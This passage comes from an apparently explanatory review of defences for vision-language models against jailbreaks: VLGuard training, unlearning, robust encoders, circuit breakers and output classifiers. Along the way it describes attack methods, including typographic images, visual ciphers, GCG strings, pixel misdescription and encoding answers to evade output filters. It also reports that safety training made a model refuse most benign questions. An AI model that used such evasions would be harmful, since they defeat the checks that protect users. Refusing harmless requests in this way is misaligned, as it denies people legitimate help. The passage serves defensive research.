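Rewording also raised the success rate on the model without safety training, so the extra attempts and new phrasing probably explain part of the increase from 0.2% to 55.0%. But rewordings without the "safe" word remained ineffective on the VLGuard model, so the word itself mattered. The VLGuard model was still safer than the model without safety training, so the training helped, but much less than the original 0.2% suggests.

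The same shortcut makes the model refuse harmless questions. VLGuard training raised the refusal rate on benign SPA-VL questions from 14.7% to 68.7%, even without rewording. The shortcut could also explain why Zong and colleagues' model refused all harmful privacy-related images after training without any privacy examples. The model may have recognised the style of the questions, although Zong and colleagues took the refusals as a sign that it had generalised to a new kind of harm.

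Chen and colleagues propose machine unlearning, which tries to remove harmful knowledge instead of teaching refusals. One of their two methods minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\|M(x)-c\,v\|_2^2\big]$$

on harmful examples $x$, where $M(x)$ is the model's state at certain layers, $v$ is a random vector and $c$ sets its length. The model's internal states for harmful material therefore become meaningless. A second part of the objective preserves its performance on ordinary tasks, and its accuracy on four tests of ordinary visual questions fell by less than two points.

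The unlearned model gave irrelevant answers to 94% of harmful questions and refused only 5%. Irrelevant answers prevent harm, but a user whose harmless question triggers one gets nonsense instead of an explanation. The comparison also favours unlearning, because the team designed its rewording around a weakness in VLGuard training. The team also tested a GCG string, which succeeded 2.3% of the time on the unlearned model and 5.5% on the VLGuard model. They had optimised the string on the original LLaVA, so an attacker who optimised one against either defended model might do better.

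### Vision encoders that resist altered pixels

Refusal training doesn't help against misdescription attacks. The vision encoder can resist them only if it gives similar vectors for an image before and after an attacker alters it. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* works toward this by training only the encoder, with random noise added to about 70% of the training images. The training took roughly three hours on one processor and was meant to lower attack success rates with little loss of helpfulness.

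Random noise is much weaker than an optimised change, as the calculation above shows, so an encoder that tolerates noise may still fail against an attacker. Adversarial training is stricter. At each step, it looks for the most damaging change within a pixel budget $\epsilon$ and trains the encoder to resist it:

$$\min_E\ \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|E(I+\delta)-E_0(I)\|_2^2\Big].$$

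Here $E_0$ is the original encoder and $E$ is the new one. This training should help most against misdescription attacks, in which the attacker must keep changes to the image too small to notice. Users who want to jailbreak a chatbot have no such limit, so training with a budget of 8 or 16 doesn't guarantee protection against them. The training also won't stop typographic images, because a robust encoder should still read their text correctly.

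### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers act later in the model, which is trained so that its internal states break down when it begins to produce harmful content. The method could therefore work however the request arrives. Rando and colleagues tested circuit breakers trained only on text on Chameleon-7B. They optimised the attacks on the protected model itself, which is a harder test than reusing attacks made on the original model. The last three rows of the table use attacks based on 20 other requests.

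| Attack | Ordinary safety training | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate image for each request, token shortcut | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Separate image for each request, vector shortcut | 70.0% | 3.8% |
| Separate text string for each request (GCG) | 63.8% | 10.0% |
| Universal image, vector shortcut | 72.5% | 10.0% |
| Universal text string (GCG) | 46.3% | 1.3% |
| Refusal direction removed | 81.3% | 5.0% |

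Protection learned from text carried over to images. The last row suggests this is because circuit breakers don't depend on the refusal signal, which harmful images often fail to trigger. Removing the internal direction associated with refusal made the ordinary model comply with most requests, but the protected model still rarely gave harmful answers.

The protected model often produced gibberish, which the automatic judges sometimes misclassified as harmful answers, so the team did not count outputs with more than 15 special characters as successful attacks. Against the universal image, the model refused 53.8% of requests and gave harmful answers to 10.0%, so about a third of its outputs were neither. That may be acceptable for harmful requests, but the defence would make the model less useful if it had the same effect on harmless ones. The attacks used the same objective as before and were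 not adapted to the circuit breakers.

### Checking the answer

An output classifier checks the model's answer, so it can be used whether the request came as typed words, a typographic image, a code of picture symbols or optimised pixels. The answer usually has to be in plain language to be useful to the attacker, so the classifier only has to recognise harmful text. An input filter has to recognise every disguise that the model can understand.

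Azulay and colleagues tested this with Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters, far fewer than a typical VLM. It flagged most of the fully compliant answers that their visual cipher produced and rarely flagged refusals. The researchers attribute its misses partly to the model's small size and partly to errors by their own judges. However, distinguishing compliance from refusal is easier than distinguishing harmful answers from legitimate ones on the same subject. A classifier that flagged every detailed answer about computer security would do well on the first task but would be useless in a product, because it would also block legitimate answers.

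Azulay and colleagues also cite Constitutional Classifiers, which they describe as accurate at detecting harmful outputs regardless of how the request was encoded. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic introduced these classifiers in 2025 and tested them through thousands of hours of red teaming, in which people try to break a system's defences.

Even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless answers than harmful ones when harmful answers are rare. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, then in a million answers it would block 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 111 harmless answers for every harmful one. The false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.01% for most blocked answers to be harmful. Running a second model on every answer also takes computing power, and a service that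 shows its answer word by word has to check it while the model is still writing.

Attackers can also target the output classifier. They can ask the model to encode its answer, just as they can encode the request, and then decode it themselves. The Multi-Faceted Attack makes the model repeat a string intended to mislead output filters. Both methods require the model to follow an extra instruction correctly, which may make the answer less useful, but stronger models should do this more reliably.

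Some answers are harmful only in context. When Wu and colleagues got GPT-4V to identify people in photographs, the prohibited answer was just a name. A classifier would need the photograph and the question to detect the violation. Anthropic's later Constitutional Classifiers++ partly address this problem by evaluating the answer together with the conversation, but a classifier that reads the input is again vulnerable to disguised requests.

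An output classifier cannot catch misdescription attacks because the resulting text is harmless, such as a description of a dog when the photograph shows a panda. Detecting the error would require checking the image again, preferably with a model that has a different vision encoder, since the altered pixels may not affect both encoders in the same way.

### Attackers who know the defence

Results can change quickly once an attacker knows what a defence relies on, even if the defence looked strong against earlier attacks, as is often the case. Gong and colleagues' hidden text and Chen and colleagues' reworded questions both show this. Zong and colleagues also tried attacks optimised with access to the model. These attacks made the models trained on VLGuard more harmful, though still safer than the originals.

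Combining defences helps only to the extent that they fail on different requests. If a fraction $a$ of attempts gets past the model and the output classifier catches a fraction $d$ of those harmful answers, then

$$a(1-d)$$

of all attempts succeed. The visual cipher made Claude Haiku 4.5 comply fully in 13.5% of individual attempts. A classifier that caught 90% of those answers would reduce this to 1.35%. Over 100 independent attempts, however, the attacker would still have a 74% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are correlated, which lowers that chance, and a provider can suspend an account after repeated flags. But an attacker who finds a way to encode the answer could make $d$ much smaller for every later attempt.

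Researchers could test whether a product should rely mainly on the model or on filters by comparing four versions of it: one with neither defence, one with safety training on images, one with input and output filters, and one with both. Attackers would know how each version worked, have the same time and number of attempts against each, and use typographic images, picture codes and adversarial images. The researchers would also send each version the same harmless inputs, including screenshots, medical pictures and memes.

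If the version with only safety training resisted attacks using new kinds of image and refused few harmless requests, that would support Gong and colleagues' emphasis on the model. If attackers kept finding new encodings that got past the trained model but not the output classifier, filters would deserve more of the effort. Testing the version with both defences would show whether they fail on the same requests. Misdescription would need a separate test of whether the model described each altered picture correctly.
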